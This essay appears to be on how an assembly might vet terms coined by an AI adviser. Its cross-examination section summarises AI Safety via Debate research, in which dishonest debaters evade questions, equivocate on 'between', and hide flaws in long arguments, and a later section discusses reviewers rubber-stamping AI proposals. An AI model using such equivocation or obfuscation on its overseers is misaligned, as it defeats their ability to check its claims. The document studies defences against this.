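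Chalmers and Yudkowsky disagree about replacement words. For disputes about what something is, Chalmers uses numbered words such as "consent-2". Yudkowsky warns against replacing a word with a newly invented one. In his follow-up, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, he asks people to picture the thing itself, such as a long, tapering wooden rod instead of a "baseball bat". Numbered words are safe enough if each stands for a phrase that everyone has accepted, and a legal text needs them. Yudkowsky's stricter rule suits open debate, where a new label would pick up associations of its own.

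The comments under *Taboo Your Words* show how the exercise can go wrong. A reader asked for an explanation of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that is good for humanity, without the word "friendly". One of the first answers used the phrase "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration", which the reader then had to ask about. Yudkowsky conceded that the technique "won't let you cross a gap of months in an hour". Delegates should therefore ban obscure substitutes too, and accept that some explanations take a long time.

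The method is also limited because some words matter in themselves, as Chalmers notes. Whether a killing counts as "murder" has legal consequences even when everybody agrees on what happened. The assembly can't dismiss an argument about "consent" as merely verbal if an existing law uses the word.

The other limit is that people may have no other words for stating a dispute. Two people may agree on every other fact about an action but disagree about whether someone ought to do it. If they ban "ought", "right" and similar words, they can no longer state their disagreement, but it is still real. Chalmers calls such concepts "bedrock" and thinks they are rare in English. "Conscious" may be another. An alien concept could be bedrock too, and delegates would then fail to restate the dispute and might wrongly conclude that nothing was at stake. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns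 that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof. An assembly should be similarly slow to dismiss a dispute because delegates can't restate it, especially if its list of permitted words is short.

### Cross-examination

A speaker can also switch between two meanings in the middle of an argument. *AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 where this caused serious trouble. The researchers wanted to know whether a non-expert judge can get correct answers from experts, as a model for supervising AI systems that know more than people do. One person argued for the right answer to a tricky physics question, another argued for a wrong one, and a judge chose between them. The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

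Free-form debates fell well short of this, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and changed the subject. The researchers then made debaters split their arguments into short claims and focus on one disputed claim at a time. This made evasion harder but exposed the problem of ambiguity.

Their simplest example is about prime numbers. The four primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each claim is true on some reading of "between", but no single reading makes the whole argument work.

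The same thing happened in a debate about a floating iceberg with air trapped inside. One debater argued that water would spill from the tub when the air escaped, because "the iceberg" would displace more water. That was true of the ice alone, which sinks lower without the air. But water spills only if the ice and air together displace more than before, and they don't. The honest debater found this hard to explain within a few hundred characters.

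The researchers' solution was cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know which claim is now under attack. In the prime number example, the debater might ask exactly what "between 5 and 10" includes. If the copy leaves out 5, the second claim is false. If it includes 5, the two ranges overlap and 5 is counted twice. If different copies give different answers, the judge can see the inconsistency.

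This suits an AI adviser because an assembly can save the adviser's state when it makes a statement and question several copies later. Suppose the adviser argues that most drugs on a list are tavels, and that tavels need special safeguards. The first claim may depend on a loose sense of "tavel", which includes any drug that contributed to the patient's approval, while the second depends on the strict sense. Delegates could ask five saved copies whether an antidepressant counts as a tavel if the patient would have approved of it anyway. If the copies say yes, the case for safeguards no longer covers every drug on the list. If they say no, the count is probably too high.

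People can't be copied, so Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used approximations, such as going back to an earlier point and replaying the debate when someone's answer had shifted. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but give no success rate. Cross-examination also tests only for consistency, so an adviser who stuck to one bad definition of "tavel" throughout could still pass.

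*Debate update*, a follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, lists cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity but describes a harder problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a few flawed steps that neither side can find. The honest debater can say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere. If one step in a 60-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks six steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

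Barnes and Christiano point out that honest arguments can be just as long as dishonest ones when experts can't use the concepts that keep their reasoning short, as Boolos's example showed. An assembly that made its adviser argue entirely in old words could therefore find the adviser's honest arguments just as hard to check.

### More entries than anyone can read

Suppose the adviser coins two words a day. By summer the glossary has over 300 entries, each with its own log of sources, versions and objections. Delegates start approving definitions without reading them, and both requirements become formalities.

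Akhtar and Freeman have the same worry about equipment records. When a reviewer approves an AI's proposals with one click, the record shows that a person agreed, but not what that person checked. They propose having a simple model sort the proposals first, so that only the uncertain ones go through a full argument. A person would still approve every proposal and could send any for full review. Akhtar and Freeman would also show only the glossary entries that a case uses.

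An assembly could adopt the short, relevant glossary as it is. The sorting needs changing, because an AI's confidence in a definition is a poor guide to how much depends on the term. "Tavel" may be easy to define, yet clause 12 may depend on it. It would be better to give full review to the terms that appear in the most draft clauses, or in the most important ones. Akhtar and Freeman are right that a named person should be accountable for the cutoff, since whoever sets it decides which words escape scrutiny.

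The assembly could also cap the number of active terms at, say, 20. To add another, the delegates would have to drop one or write the new term out in full. The cap might tempt the adviser to use old words for new ideas, so it would work only alongside the exercise of banning words.

### Four versions of the rule

So far the translation requirement has meant defining a term before anyone uses it, but there are at least three alternatives. Nobody has tested any of the four in a deliberation, so the comparison is based on how each would probably have worked for "tavel".

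| Version | What it protects | What it costs | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition before any use | Delegates' first impressions of a term | Delays half-formed ideas and favours hasty definitions | Concepts that people can learn only from examples, and partially definable ones if the definition has to be complete |
| Definition before a binding decision | People who have to obey the decision | An undefined term can shape opinion for months | The same concepts, but only from the final text |
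| Provisional admission with a review date | The assembly's freedom to correct or drop a term | Time for reviews, and habits that are hard to break | No grade of concept at first; at review, any term that people apply inconsistently |
| Admission after an independent group learns the term from examples | Most delegates from early exposure, and everyone from terms with no stable meaning | Weeks of work, and a possible change in the group's own values | Concepts of any grade that the group can't learn |

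The first two versions would also exclude jointly definable terms if the glossary didn't allow shared entries.

Requiring a **definition before any use** would have done little about "tavel". The adviser could have defined the word within a minute of coining it, and the delegates could then have used it all day. It took them a week of working with the definition to notice that it covered parenthood. The rule is most useful when people will vote the same afternoon and have no time to correct a mistake. It also blocks undefined slogans.

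**Definition before a binding decision** follows Habermas's threshold between free discussion and lawmaking. Delegates could have argued about tavels in January and used that experience to write a better definition in February. Clause 12 would still have been clear to doctors and patients. But the delegates might have grouped the widower's drug with parenthood for weeks before anyone asked whether the comparison was fair, and a late definition wouldn't necessarily undo the effect of that grouping on what they cared about. A term that can only be partly defined could still enter the law if the clause specified how to treat the cases the definition leaves open.

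**Provisional admission** would have let "tavel" in on 12 January with a working definition and an expiry date of 12 April. Before then, newcomers would sort cases using only the definition, and delegates would try to restate a recent dispute without the word. The monthly check for drift in meaning would add evidence. The term should lapse unless a majority votes to keep it, because otherwise every term would stay whenever the agenda was too crowded for a vote. The main weakness is that by April the word would be in draft clauses and speeches, so delegates would be reluctant to give it up. The provenance record helps by listing the drafts that would need rewriting.

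**Admission after an independent group reports back** is the only version designed for concepts that nobody can define. Twelve people from outside the assembly might study 40 treatments that the adviser had sorted, then sort new ones and try to write their own definition. They would also answer questions about the treatments before and after, as would a similar group that hadn't seen the examples. If the first group had become much more hostile to memory drugs, the delegates would know about this effect before they first saw the word.

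The adviser's choice of examples could mislead the group. If most of the tavels among the 40 treatments were memory drugs, the group might think "tavel" means "drug that erases memories" and miss the point about approval. Someone other than the adviser should therefore choose the treatments. The whole procedure would be excessive for "tavel", which can be explained in a sentence.

The second and third versions work best together. An assembly can admit most terms provisionally, with a working definition and a log entry from the first day, and require a tested definition before a term enters a binding text. It can reserve the independent group for important terms that are hard to define. In a month-long convention, review dates would have to fall within a week or so. If the delegates then adopted a one-year temporary constitution, every AI-introduced term in it could expire when they met to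 renegotiate.
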